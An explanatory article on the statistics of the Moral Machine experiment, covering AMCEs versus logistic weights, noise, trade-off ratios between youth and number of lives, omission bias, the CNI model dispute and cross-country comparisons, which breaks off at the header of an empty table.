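The log-odds in the last column are close to logistic weights but not identical. "Young over old" covers three kinds of pair: a child against an adult, an adult against an elderly person, and a child against an elderly person. If these are equally common, with one character on each side, and a child scores +1, an adult 0 and an elderly person −1, the difference is 1 in two thirds of the dilemmas and 2 in the rest. A weight of 0.83 per unit then reproduces the overall 74.5 percent by predicting 70 percent for pairs that differ by 1 and 84 percent for a child against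 an elderly person. In the data of Agrawal and colleagues, 83 or 93 percent saved a boy over an elderly man, which is also a wide gap for a pair that differs by 2. Fitness dilemmas mix large people, ordinary adults and athletes in the same way, and their 58 percent corresponds to a weight of about 0.24 per unit.

The conversion also leaves out the other features of the dilemma. Suppose half of the age dilemmas include a crossing signal that shifts the log-odds by 1.1, favoring the young as often as it counts against them. The S-shaped curve flattens out at high probabilities, so the young gain less from a favorable signal than they lose from an unfavorable one. An overall rate of 74.5 percent then requires a weight for youth of about 1.2, not 1.07. A regression that includes the signal would recover the larger number. Weights converted from AMCEs will therefore usually be somewhat smaller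 than weights fitted to the individual choices.

### One to four extra lives

The effect of 0.51 for number is an average over dilemmas in which the larger group had one, two, three or four extra characters. Awad and colleagues plotted the four effects separately and noted that the one for two extra characters coincides with the average. That is enough to test a model with a fixed weight per life. If two extra lives add 1.13 to the log-odds, each life adds 0.56, and the model predicts:

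| Extra characters | Log-odds | Share saving the larger group | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 64% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 75.5% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 84% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 90% | 0.81 |

The published figure shows about 1.5 million observations for each of the four cases, so the model predicts an overall effect equal to the plain average of the last column, 0.57. The observed average was 0.51, which suggests that the third and fourth extra lives add less than the model assumes. The counts are a little puzzling, because the sampling procedure in the supplement would produce a single extra character in about half of the number dilemmas. With that mix, the model predicts an average of 0.43, which is too low, so the first extra life would have to count for more than 0.56. With either mix, the real curve is flatter than a fixed weight per life allows.

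If each additional person saved adds less support than the last, a model with a single weight for the difference in group size will underestimate support for saving two people over one, overestimate support for saving five over one, or both. It also treats two against one the same as five against four. A researcher can test whether support rises evenly with the difference by giving each difference from one to four its own 0/1 input and checking whether the four weights rise in equal steps. If the ratio of the group sizes matters more than the difference, the logarithm of group size is a better input than the count.

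A curve can be flat even if people value the fourth life as much as the first. Some respondents may save whichever side has more characters, without counting how many more. The extra characters also came from all twenty types, so some were dogs, cats or criminals.

### The same preferences in a different experiment

The AMCE depends on which groups the experiment sets against each other. Suppose that half of the age dilemmas had matched young people with young people and old people with old people. One of the two groups in a matched pair always survives, so the young would then be spared with probability

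½ × 0.745 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6225,

and the old with probability ½ × 0.255 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3775. The AMCE would be 0.245, half the published figure, although neither the respondents' preferences nor the logistic weight had changed.

Awad and colleagues predicted this halving for five of their effects. They also expected the effects of swerving, being a pedestrian and crossing legally to grow, which makes sense because these features decide the outcome when the groups are alike. The order of the nine effects, which readers often take as a ranking of moral priorities, therefore depends partly on the design.

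Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, recommend analyzing each choice as one observation instead of splitting it into two rows. A researcher can then report the share of choices between the young and the old that went to the young. That share would be 74.5 percent with or without the matched pairs.

A second attribute can also shrink an AMCE, as matched pairs do. Respondents with a youth weight of 1.07 have an AMCE of 0.49 when only age affects their choices. If a second attribute shifts the log-odds by 2, half the time in favor of the young and half the time against them, these respondents save the young in 96 percent of the favorable cases and 28 percent of the unfavorable ones, or 62 percent overall. The AMCE falls to 0.24.

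Something similar probably explains why the published effects of single characters look so small. A girl's probability of being spared is only 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's is only 0.16 lower, even though the effect for humans over pets is 0.58. Awad and colleagues calculated the single-character effects from the completely random dilemmas, in which a lone character could face any group of one to five. When a lone character faces four people, the difference in number will often decide the choice, so it makes little difference whether the lone character is a woman or a girl. The 0.15 and the 0.49 therefore can't be compared as measures of how much youth counts.

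Logistic weights are more stable when the mix of dilemmas changes, but they will still shift if the model leaves out an interaction, such as the one between children and the crossing signal.

### Preference divided by noise

Let x be the difference between two groups on some attribute and w the importance that respondents attach to it. They save group A when

w · x + σ · ε > 0,

where ε is random noise with the standard logistic distribution and σ measures how much of it there is. Dividing by σ does not change whether the left side is positive, so the condition is the same as

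(w/σ) · x + ε > 0,

and the probability of saving A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(w/σ) · x)). The regression can estimate only β = w/σ.

Two groups of respondents could give the same importance to youth and to the number of lives, but one might answer carefully (σ = 1) and the other in a hurry (σ = 2).

| | Careful sample | Hurried sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for youth | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight per extra life | 0.6 | 0.3 |
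| Ratio of the two weights | 2 | 2 |
| Share saving the young | 77% | 65% |
| AMCE of youth | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Noise shrinks the AMCE along with the weights, so switching from weights to probabilities does not remove its effect. The ratio of the weights stays the same only if the noise is equally strong for both attributes. Comparisons between countries have the same problem.

Answers to this kind of survey can be very noisy. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies in political science, using 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents. When people faced the same pair of options twice, a few moments apart, they made the same choice only about 75 percent of the time. Clayton and colleagues treat this inconsistency as "swapping error", meaning that each person has a true preference but sometimes reports the opposite.

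If everyone swaps their answer with probability τ, independently each time, a person's two answers to the same question agree with probability (1 − τ)² + τ². An agreement rate of 0.75 therefore implies τ = 0.146. Swapping multiplies a difference in probability by 1 − 2τ, or 0.71. If Moral Machine visitors were equally inconsistent, the effect of 0.49 for youth would be 0.69 without swapping, with 85 percent of choices favoring the young.

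Applying that correction to the Moral Machine would require further evidence. Pictures of a road accident may be easier to judge than profiles of political candidates, and the experiment did not repeat dilemmas in a way that would let researchers measure its error rate. A respondent who is torn between two groups can also answer differently on two occasions without making a mistake, and the correction would misrepresent that person's doubt as a firm preference.

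### Trading youth against lives

A ratio of two weights from the same dataset can express one attribute in units of another. Consider a younger person alone on one side and an older person with x companions on the other. The difference in age adds 1.07 to the log-odds of saving the younger person, and each companion subtracts 0.56. Respondents would be evenly divided when

1.07 = 0.56 · x,

which gives x = 1.9. One younger person would therefore balance about three people, one of them older. That is close to the ratios of 2.22 and 2.88 in the Swedish road survey, and far below the seven and eleven in the American telephone survey.

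This result depends little on the assumption that every life adds the same amount, because it is close to the observed effect of two extra characters. Larger trades do depend on that assumption. Adding up the age scores gives five younger people an advantage over five older people worth 9.5 lives, and no Moral Machine dilemma had that many extra characters.

The weight of 0.56 for number comes from a mixed population of adults, children, criminals and pets, so it does not give the value of an additional elderly person. The weights for age and number also come from separate sets of dilemmas, and the two factors conflict directly only in the random dilemma, at most once per session. A researcher who wants to rely on the ratio can test it by finding random dilemmas in which the older group is larger by about two people and checking whether choices split evenly.

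AMCEs are unsuitable for this calculation. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of hiring, warns that differences between AMCEs are not rates at which people would trade one attribute for another. One reason is that an AMCE cannot exceed 1, which compresses large effects. The preference for humans over pets is 3.6 times the preference for fit people when measured by AMCE, but 4.1 times when measured in log-odds.

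Some people would not trade one attribute for another at any exchange rate. *Lexicographic preferences in candidate choice* tests whether voters choose by party first and consider a candidate's gender and race only, or mainly, once the party is right. A Moral Machine respondent might likewise always save the larger group, even if it is larger by only one person, and use age only to break ties.

A pooled regression hides such respondents. If half the population puts number first and the other half puts youth first, the model still produces two finite weights and a reasonable-looking exchange rate, even though nobody makes that trade-off. The ratio can still help predict how a crowd will divide, but researchers should not report it as the rate at which a typical person trades youth against number. Plotting the share who save the younger group against the number of additional people on the other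 side can help reveal such rules. The share declines gradually if people make a trade-off, but if they put number first, it drops suddenly at one extra person and changes little after that.

### How many people, and how strongly

Paulo and colleagues discuss a survey by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that asked people directly whom self-driving cars should save. When respondents had only two options, 96.1 percent wanted the cars to save children over elderly people, and 99.6 percent wanted them to save more lives over fewer. The corresponding Moral Machine shares are 74.5 and 75.5 percent.

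These results are compatible. The survey counted people who lean one way when no other factor is involved. The Moral Machine counted choices in which signals, swerving and passengers could outweigh age, and many of its "young" characters were ordinary adults. Noise and differences between the samples may also explain some of the gap.

The 74.5 percent could mean that every respondent saves the young 74.5 percent of the time, or that 74.5 percent of respondents always save the young and the rest never do. The AMCE and the pooled weight are the same in both cases.

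A full session includes two age dilemmas, and these can help to distinguish the two populations. If everyone leans the same way, a person's two answers agree with probability

0.745² + 0.255² = 0.62.

If everyone follows a fixed rule, each person's two answers always agree. Otherwise, the share of people whose two answers agree exceeds 0.62 by twice the variance of the individual probabilities. A share of 0.75, for example, would imply a variance of 0.065, or a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between people. This method measures how much people differ, but not whether they waver, because a person whose two answers conflict may have followed the crossing signal both times.

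The published effects alone set a minimum for m, the fraction of respondents who save the young in more than half of their age dilemmas. The overall share of age dilemmas in which the young are saved is highest if these respondents always save the young and everyone else does so half the time. That maximum is m + (1 − m)/2. Setting it equal to the observed share, 0.745, gives m = 0.49, so the smallest possible fraction equals the AMCE, provided that respondents are weighted by how many dilemmas they answered.

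By this reasoning, at least 58 percent of respondents lean towards humans over pets, and at least 51 percent towards the larger group. For youth the minimum falls just short of a majority, although the direct survey suggests that the true figure is much higher. For fitness the minimum is only 16 percent, because the whole effect could come from one respondent in six who always saves the athlete while the rest ignore fitness. It is therefore much riskier to conclude that people prefer to save the fit than that they prefer to save humans.

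An AMCE can even have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Suppose that 60 percent of respondents follow the crossing signal and save the older group when there is no signal, while 40 percent always save the young. A third of the dilemmas have no signal, and in the others the signal favors each side equally often. The signal-followers then save the young a third of the time, so respondents overall save the young 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 = 60 percent of the time. The AMCE is +0.20 in favor of the young, although most respondents would save the older group if nothing else differed.

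A minority with intense views can outweigh a majority with mild ones in an average marginal component effect (AMCE), so the AMCE may differ from what most people prefer. The political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik raised this objection and concluded that the AMCE is of little use for the questions that interest political scientists. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites them when it cautions that its own AMCEs are not majority preferences.

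Defenders of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. They point out that every average effect combines direction and strength, and that counting how many people prefer an attribute can also mislead. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate if two candidates were otherwise identical, yet handedness would hardly ever decide a vote, so an AMCE near zero describes its role in elections better than a large majority would. In an experiment that resembles an election, the AMCE equals the average change in a candidate's share of the vote. The defenders agree that it does not show how many people prefer an attribute. They recommend asking people about that directly, because each person makes too few choices in the experiment to be classified individually.

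A regulator considering the rule "save the young when nothing else differs" for self-driving cars needs to know how many people support it. The AMCE does not provide that number, so Abramson and his coauthors have the stronger case on this question. An AMCE or a logistic model is more useful than a count of supporters for predicting how respondents will judge a varied set of accidents, because the strength of each preference then matters as much as its direction.

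### What a weight for age or fitness may contain

A respondent who saves a boy over an elderly man may be thinking of the years the boy has left, may see children as innocent or defenseless, or may be thinking of the long life the man has already had. The last reason is known as the fair innings argument, which holds that people who have not yet had a full life have a stronger claim to be saved. The Moral Machine showed age as a picture and never varied these considerations separately, so a single weight combines them all.

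The earlier surveys suggest that years of life left are not the whole explanation. On rough life expectancies, a 20-year-old American has about 57 years left and a 60-year-old about 21, a ratio of less than three to one, but the telephone survey by Cropper and colleagues found a ratio of seven to one. It also found a higher ratio for 30-year-olds than for 20-year-olds, which would not happen if people were only counting remaining years. In the Swedish survey, a 30-year-old would have about three and a half times as many years left as a 70-year-old, but the respondents' ratios were below three.

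The age weight may also partly reflect blame. Agrawal and colleagues found that respondents blamed a boy less for crossing on a red light when no adult was with him. But respondents also strongly preferred saving a boy to saving an elderly man when there was no signal and neither was breaking a rule. Excusing children for illegal crossing can therefore explain only part of the preference.

Gros, Kester and colleagues, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), tried to measure such reasons separately. They recruited 89 participants at a Dutch university, 78 percent of them students, and analyzed the answers of 87. Each participant read 24 scenarios and chose one of two actions for a self-driving car, or neither. The descriptions varied six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger,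 fair innings, the legality of the car's action and environmental damage.

For scenarios with severe injury or death, the logit model gave these weights, where a lower number means that participants were more reluctant to choose the action:

| Victim's stage of life | Weight | Victim's responsibility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life (80 or older) | 0 | Fully responsible | 0 |
| Close to full (50–70) | −0.33 | Partly responsible | −1.40 |
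| Partial (20–49) | −1.77 | Not responsible | −1.89 |
| Minimal (child) | −1.30 | Victim of external factors | −1.47 |

Age still mattered when the description stated how much the victim was to blame, so the preference for younger people is not just a judgment about responsibility. The differences between specific age groups are much less certain. Participants appear more reluctant to harm a young adult than a child, but the standard errors of those two weights are 0.63 and 0.66. Many of the estimates were also so strongly correlated that Gros and colleagues had to drop or merge several inputs before testing the model on new choices. It predicted 63.8 percent of those choices correctly.

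The study also does not isolate fair innings. It described this attribute by age band, so a participant who cared about remaining years, or who felt protective towards children, would have produced the same weight. Gros and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in their classification, which lists age under vulnerability, social usefulness and fair innings. Participants' comments suggest that the reasons also interact, since several said that responsibility mattered less to them when the victim was a child.

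The results also illustrate the problem of scale. Gros and colleagues fitted a separate model to scenarios with at most minor injuries. They conclude that age and responsibility matter more when lives are at stake, because the weights are larger in the severe scenarios. The weights for a child and someone over 80 differ by 1.30 in the severe scenarios and 0.32 in the mild ones, and the weights for no responsibility and full responsibility differ by 1.89 and 0.49. But the ratio of the age gap to the responsibility gap is nearly the same in both, at 0.69 and 0.65. Less noise in the severe scenarios would produce this pattern even if priorities stayed the same. Noise cannot be the only difference, though, because the gap between moderate distress and severe trauma is smaller in the severe scenarios (0.55) than in the mild ones (1.46).

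To separate fair innings from years left, a researcher has to vary age and life expectancy independently. If a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old both have ten years to live, fair innings favors the 30-year-old and years left favors neither. If two 30-year-olds have ten and fifty years to live, years left favors the one with fifty, while fair innings treats them alike. A model with both inputs could then estimate a weight for each.

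The weight for fitness is even harder to interpret, because some of the possible reasons conflict. Respondents may expect the athlete to live longer, blame the large person for being overweight, or find the athlete more appealing. A respondent who thinks that vulnerable people deserve more protection might favor the large person. The small overall effect of 0.16 could mean that strong reasons mostly cancel out or that hardly anyone cares about fitness.

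Respondents also had to recognize the characters from small icons. They could click a button to read a description. Awad and colleagues found that the attributes had larger effects among those who did, and suggest that the published effects may therefore be too small. But respondents chose whether to click, and those who did may be more careful in general. Randomly assigning respondents to see the same dilemmas as either icons or text would separate the two explanations. It would also show whether "large" in a drawing and "overweight" in a sentence get the same weight.

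## Reading the intervention term

The intervention weight is a constant that the model adds to the value of whichever group survives if the car stays on course. Unlike the weights for age, fitness and number, it does not depend on who the victims are. As in the earlier examples, a positive weight means a preference for staying.

### Doing harm, allowing harm and omission bias

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* illustrates this with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past in time only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards the man, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. The same two lives are at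 stake in both versions, yet it seems that Bob may not push the boulder in the first but may drive on in the second.

Doing and allowing harm are not quite the same as action and inaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, which Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh revised in 2025, gives examples where someone seems to do harm by not acting or to allow harm by acting, though philosophers disagree about them. An actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and a donor lets a child starve by phoning a lawyer to cancel a payment. The Moral Machine varies only whether the car turns, so connecting the intervention weight with killing and letting die requires a further argument.

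Omission bias is the related tendency to judge harm through inaction as less wrong and blameworthy than harm through action. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, cite a 1990 experiment by Ritov and Baron in which many people opposed a vaccine even though its side effects would kill half as many people as the disease. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between omissions and actions, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and there was some sign that journals had favored positive results.

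### What an average of 53 percent can hide

Awad and colleagues report an effect of 0.06 for inaction, the smallest of their nine. Respondents therefore let the car stay on course in about 53 percent of decisions and made it swerve in 47 percent. This split corresponds to a weight of 0.12. The standard error is 0.0004, so chance does not explain the effect.

As with youth, other differences between the groups shrink this effect. If those differences shift the log-odds by 2, half the time towards staying and half the time towards swerving, the weight must be 0.29 to produce the same 53 percent. The preference for staying is much stronger in some simple dilemmas. When Agrawal and colleagues' respondents chose between a man and a woman with no signal, they let the car stay on course 81 percent of the time if it was heading for the man and 49 percent if it was heading for the woman. The average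 is 65 percent, and the two rates imply a weight of about 0.7.

The 0.06 averages over people as well as dilemmas. Some respondents may always let the car stay on course, some may prefer it to act, and others may not care. Counting how often each person chooses to stay would help distinguish these types of respondent. All 13 dilemmas in a session offer a choice between staying and swerving. The software randomly assigns the groups of characters to the two outcomes, so someone who decides based only on the characters will stay about half the time.

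| Invented population | Average number of stays in 13 | Standard deviation | Share who stay all 13 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays with a probability of 53% | 6.9 | 1.8 | 0.03% |
| 6% always stay, 94% ignore the maneuver | 6.9 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 30% always stay, 24% always swerve, 46% ignore the maneuver | 6.9 | 4.9 | 30% |

A person who ignores the maneuver has one chance in 8,192 of staying all 13 times, so a single session is enough to spot someone with a strict rule, but not someone with a milder preference. Someone who stays 65 percent of the time will average between eight and nine stays per session, but a person with no preference has a 29 percent chance of staying at least eight times.

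Fitting a separate intervention weight for each person improves on the count because it accounts for who was in each group. If some people always stay and others always swerve, the model should allow for separate clusters of weights instead of a single bell curve.

### Other reasons for staying on course

If an experiment always showed the "stay" outcome on the left, a habit of clicking on the left could look like a preference for inaction. If 6 percent of clicks went to the left-hand picture regardless of its content and the rest split evenly, staying would get 53 percent, which is the whole published effect. Awad and colleagues prevented this by randomizing the positions. Phones showed one outcome at a time, and the software randomized which one was the default. A habit of accepting the default therefore adds noise, which shrinks every weight, but does not favor staying. When the team calculated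 the effects separately for each position, the results were very similar.

Tired visitors might also let the car carry on to avoid deciding. The effects changed little from the first dilemma of a session to the thirteenth, so fatigue probably doesn't explain much of the preference.

A preference for saving passengers could also be mistaken for a preference for staying in the lane if the barrier were always in the other lane, because staying would then always save the passengers. The software sometimes put the barrier straight ahead, so that staying killed them, and a model can therefore estimate the two preferences separately.

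Beliefs about the lanes are harder to rule out, because the group that dies if the car stays is always the group in its path. Respondents may favor staying because they assume that these people stepped out in front of the car, or that the people in the other lane were safe and should remain so. Someone who thinks the car's lane was the safe place to cross would lean towards swerving. Crossing signals establish who is at fault, so a researcher can estimate separate intervention weights for scenarios with and without them. Where there is no signal, researchers would have to ask respondents directly about fault to learn what they assumed.

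Staying on course is also what the car will do if nobody decides anything. Awad and colleagues paired every "stay" with a "swerve" because they thought a car should always be able to do nothing, so the data cannot separate a dislike of intervening from a preference for whatever is already under way. A new experiment could separate them by including cars that have already begun to turn, where someone must decide to straighten them.

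### Whether a swerving car kills

A respondent who believes that killing is worse than letting die may still not apply this belief to a self-driving car. In Philippa Foot's original trolley problem, the driver of a runaway trolley must choose between killing one person and killing five. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander, who must choose between killing one person and letting five die. If the car is like the driver, it kills someone whether it stays on course or swerves, so the distinction between killing and letting die gives no reason to prefer staying on course.

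Woollard gives some support to this comparison. A human driver who is too frightened to steer away from a pedestrian counts as doing harm, because we treat the car almost as an extension of the driver's body. In another case, a self-driving car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The passenger will die from the delay if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that continuing would be a way of doing harm.

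She also argues that one reason for permitting people to allow harm carries over poorly to cars. The permission protects people from having to use their bodies and belongings for the benefit of others. An empty car has no body in this sense, and programmers don't have to do more to make it swerve than to make it stay. Woollard leaves open whether a car's staying and swerving are always equivalent. She thinks existing concepts may not settle the question and society may have to settle it by convention.

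A small intervention weight is therefore weak evidence that respondents reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm. They may accept the distinction for people but think a car kills whether or not it intervenes.

### Separating norms from inaction

The CNI model measures the preference for inaction separately from the moral norms that often coincide with it. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model, which is named for consequences, norms and inaction. In the usual dilemma, acting saves more people but breaks a norm, so refusing to act may reflect indifference to the numbers, respect for the norm or a dislike of acting. The researchers added dilemmas in which a norm requires action. In one story, a surgeon could kill a patient to provide organs for others. In the reversed version, another surgeon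 is about to do this, and the respondent could intervene. The researchers also varied whether acting would do more good than harm.

The model assumes that an answer follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I, where I = 0.5 means no preference between acting and not acting. The last two columns of the table below apply the formulas to two invented populations.

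| Dilemma | Probability of inaction | C = 0.2, N = 0.3, I = 0.5 | C = 0.2, N = 0, I = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids action, benefits exceed costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 52% | 52% |
| Norm forbids action, costs exceed benefits | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 72% | 72% |
| Norm requires action, benefits exceed costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 28% | 52% |
| Norm requires action, costs exceed benefits | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 48% | 72% |

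When the norm forbids action, a population that respects norms and has no general preference for inaction gives the same answers as one that ignores norms and prefers inaction. Only the reversed dilemmas, in which the norm requires action, distinguish the two.

In the Moral Machine, every swerve kills someone who would otherwise have lived, so its dilemmas resemble the two rows in which a norm forbids action. Those rows determine C, which is the difference between them, and the combination N + (1 − N)I, which is 0.65 for both populations. They do not determine N and I separately. A single intervention weight has the same limitation, because it mixes a norm against killing with a general preference for inaction. The weight does not also include sensitivity to consequences if the model has a good term for number, because the larger group is sometimes in the car's path and sometimes not.

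Estimating C, N and I separately can change how an experiment is interpreted. People who have to do a second mental task while answering make fewer choices that save the greater number, and earlier researchers concluded that the distraction interfered with weighing harms and benefits. In two studies with the CNI model, the second task instead raised I, from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.46 to 0.55, and did not significantly change C or N.

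The wording of the question also matters. The value of I was 0.48 and 0.44 when people judged whether an action was acceptable, but 0.61 and 0.58 when they said whether they would do it themselves. Participants in the Moral Machine say what a car should do, which is closer to judging an action than to performing one. This may be another reason its inaction effect is small.

### The dispute over the CNI model

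Baron and Goodwin reject the idea that a preference for inaction is separate from moral norms. "First, do no harm" is a moral rule, and someone who follows it consistently will avoid acting whenever the action causes harm. They also doubt that researchers can reverse action and inaction while keeping everything else equal. The norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm that one must stop a colleague from killing one, and stopping a colleague can have other consequences, such as retaliation. The difference between the two norms would then look like a general preference for inaction.

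Their other objection concerns answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. The model relies on these "perverse" answers to estimate I, and they were common in the 2017 data. In one study, 29 percent of respondents favored action when both considerations opposed it, and 32 percent opposed action when both favored it. Baron and Goodwin suspected that many of these people had understood the cases differently from the researchers. They asked 100 people to make such choices and then to say which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favored. For two of the original stories, 26 to 40 percent of the answers were perverse by the researchers' classification but only 4 to 9 percent by the respondents' own. Some respondents may have adjusted these judgments to fit their choices, so the lower figures may be too low.

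Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) concede in their reply, *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, that the I parameter may reflect either an aversion to causing harm or a response habit unrelated to morality. They say the model summarizes behavior and does not describe the thoughts behind it. In their view, respondents' own classifications are the wrong test because people can follow a norm without consciously thinking of it. They report that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. They also found that one of their six basic stories, about a ransom for a kidnapped journalist, did not work as intended. Removing it left the statistical conclusion unchanged in 23 of 24 comparisons.

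In a second article with the same main title, Baron and Goodwin (2021) accept that the model fits well but point out that a well-fitting model can still misestimate what it is meant to measure. They imagine a choice between offering everyone a medical test that saves 1,000 lives and offering a random half of them a better test that saves 1,100. Suppose half the respondents always choose equal treatment, half always choose the greater number of lives, and nobody gives a perverse answer. Then C is 0.5 and N is 1, so the factor (1 − N) is zero, I drops out of every formula, and the data cannot show whether anyone prefers inaction.

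They also treated the four kinds of dilemma in the 2017 data as a four-item test of the preference for action and found that its reliability was close to zero. Gawronski and colleagues had themselves reported a reliability of only 0.35 for I, compared with 0.65 for C and 0.67 for N, in studies that gave each person 48 dilemmas. These figures are a reason not to treat one person's intervention weight, fitted to 13 choices, as a stable trait.

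The Moral Machine avoids one problem with the CNI dilemmas, because switching the group in the car's path does not require a new story with a different norm. But neither design shows why people prefer inaction. Baron and Goodwin suggest measuring the preference in cases where the consequences are equal and no norm favors either option, such as a vaccine that is exactly as harmful as going without it.

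The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Frances Kamm in which a bystander could turn a trolley away from five people and towards five others. Kamm thinks it clear that the bystander must not turn it. The nearest equivalent for a self-driving car is a choice between staying on course and swerving when the groups in the two paths are identical. Respondents who apply Kamm's reasoning should always stay, while those who see no difference should split evenly. To check whether a preference for staying is specifically moral, a researcher could repeat the question with two identical empty boxes in place of the people.

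## Comparing weights across countries and cultures

The weights for age, number and inaction in the last two sections are averages over respondents worldwide. Awad and colleagues located Moral Machine respondents by their internet addresses and calculated the nine average effects (AMCEs) separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents.

### Three groups of countries

They put the nine effects on a common scale by converting each one to a z-score, which is the country's effect minus the average across countries, divided by the standard deviation across countries. A z-score of −1 for youth means that a country's preference for the young is one standard deviation below the average. The distance between two countries is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their nine z-scores.

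The clustering procedure, Ward's method, starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds the least variation within groups. Shortly before all the countries merge into one group, three large groups remain, which Awad and colleagues call Western, Eastern and Southern.

| Group | Typical members | How its preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger for staying on course |
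| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker for the young and for higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and places with French influence | Stronger for the young, higher status, women and the fit; weaker for humans over pets |

The groups hardly differ in how much they favor pedestrians over passengers or people crossing legally over people crossing illegally.

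This kind of procedure always produces groups, even from data without any, so Awad and colleagues compared the result with an existing map of cultures based on surveys of values. They divided the countries into nine clusters, the same number as the map's cultural groups. About 59 percent of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. The match was loose, though, with Brazil in the same cluster as Poland and Russia, and Vietnam and Tunisia in the same cluster as the United States and Britain.

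There is also nothing special about having three clusters. The team scored several clustering methods on two standard measures of how compact and well separated the clusters are. With only a few clusters, a different method scored better than Ward's on each measure. The three groups are a convenient summary of a gradual pattern, and a model should not treat them as three separate moral codes.

### What the differences go with

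Awad and colleagues also tested whether the effects vary with other characteristics of countries. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Characteristic of the country | Effect in the Moral Machine | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
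| Income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States on all nine effects | 0.49 | 72 |

The individualism score measures how far a culture emphasizes the individual over the group, and it is based largely on questionnaires given to IBM employees around the world. Cultural distance is calculated from answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values.

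These correlations are moderate. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographic distance from the United States together accounted for 18 percent of the variation in how much countries' moral preferences differed from American ones. Where the rule of law was one standard deviation stronger, the effect for crossing legally was 3.4 percentage points larger.

The researchers suggest reasons for several of the correlations but do not claim to have identified causes. Collectivist cultures emphasize respect for older people, for instance, which would explain a weaker preference for the young. People who are used to weak institutions may judge someone who crosses on red less harshly. According to the supplement, the correlation with inequality could come from who visited the website, since wealthier people may be overrepresented among the visitors, especially in unequal countries.

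Countries are also not independent observations. Neighbors share history, religion, language and trade, so a characteristic that follows ancestry can correlate with moral preferences without influencing them. Awad and colleagues found that genetic distance from the United States, measured on genes that have no effect on behavior, has a correlation of 0.58 with distance in moral preferences, higher than the correlation for cultural distance. They interpret this as a sign that culture passes down along lines of ancestry. It also means that the usual p-values, which treat countries as independent, make the other correlations look more certain than they are.

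### What a standardized score leaves out

A z-score shows where a country stands relative to others, but not whether its respondents have a preference. The Southern group has low z-scores for sparing humans, yet even the lowest country effects on this attribute are around 0.3, which means respondents in those countries saved the humans in about 65 percent of species dilemmas.

Scores that run from the weakest country to the strongest are even easier to misread. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use scores of this type from the Moral Machine's public website, which ranks 117 countries:

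score = (country's effect − weakest effect) / (strongest effect − weakest effect).

Japan's score of 0.00 for sparing the larger group means that it had the weakest preference of all 130 countries, not that it had none. Its unstandardized effect is 0.374, and Japanese respondents saved the larger group in about 69 percent of number dilemmas, compared with 75.5 percent worldwide. Japan's preference was therefore weak relative to other countries but still clear. Ng and Kasneci point this out, and add that all 130 countries had positive effects for number, youth and status. They also describe a score of 0.50 as the median country, but it is the midpoint between the lowest and highest countries, and most countries could lie on one side of it.

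A single extreme value can considerably change countries' scores for youth. Ng and Kasneci could reproduce the website's figures only by leaving out Guernsey and Réunion, two small territories with the strongest preferences for the young. Including them lowers the four countries' scores by up to 0.12, even though their respondents' preferences are the same. The largest fall must be Mexico's, from 0.68 to 0.56, because the change is proportional to the score.

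These figures are enough to work back to the effects themselves. Let m be the weakest country's effect. The strongest effect is 0.642 with Guernsey and 0.585 without the two territories, so

(0.642 − m) / (0.585 − m) = 0.68 / 0.56,

which gives m ≈ 0.32. The other countries' effects follow from their scores:

| Country | Score for youth | Approximate AMCE | Share saving the younger group |
|---|---|---|---|
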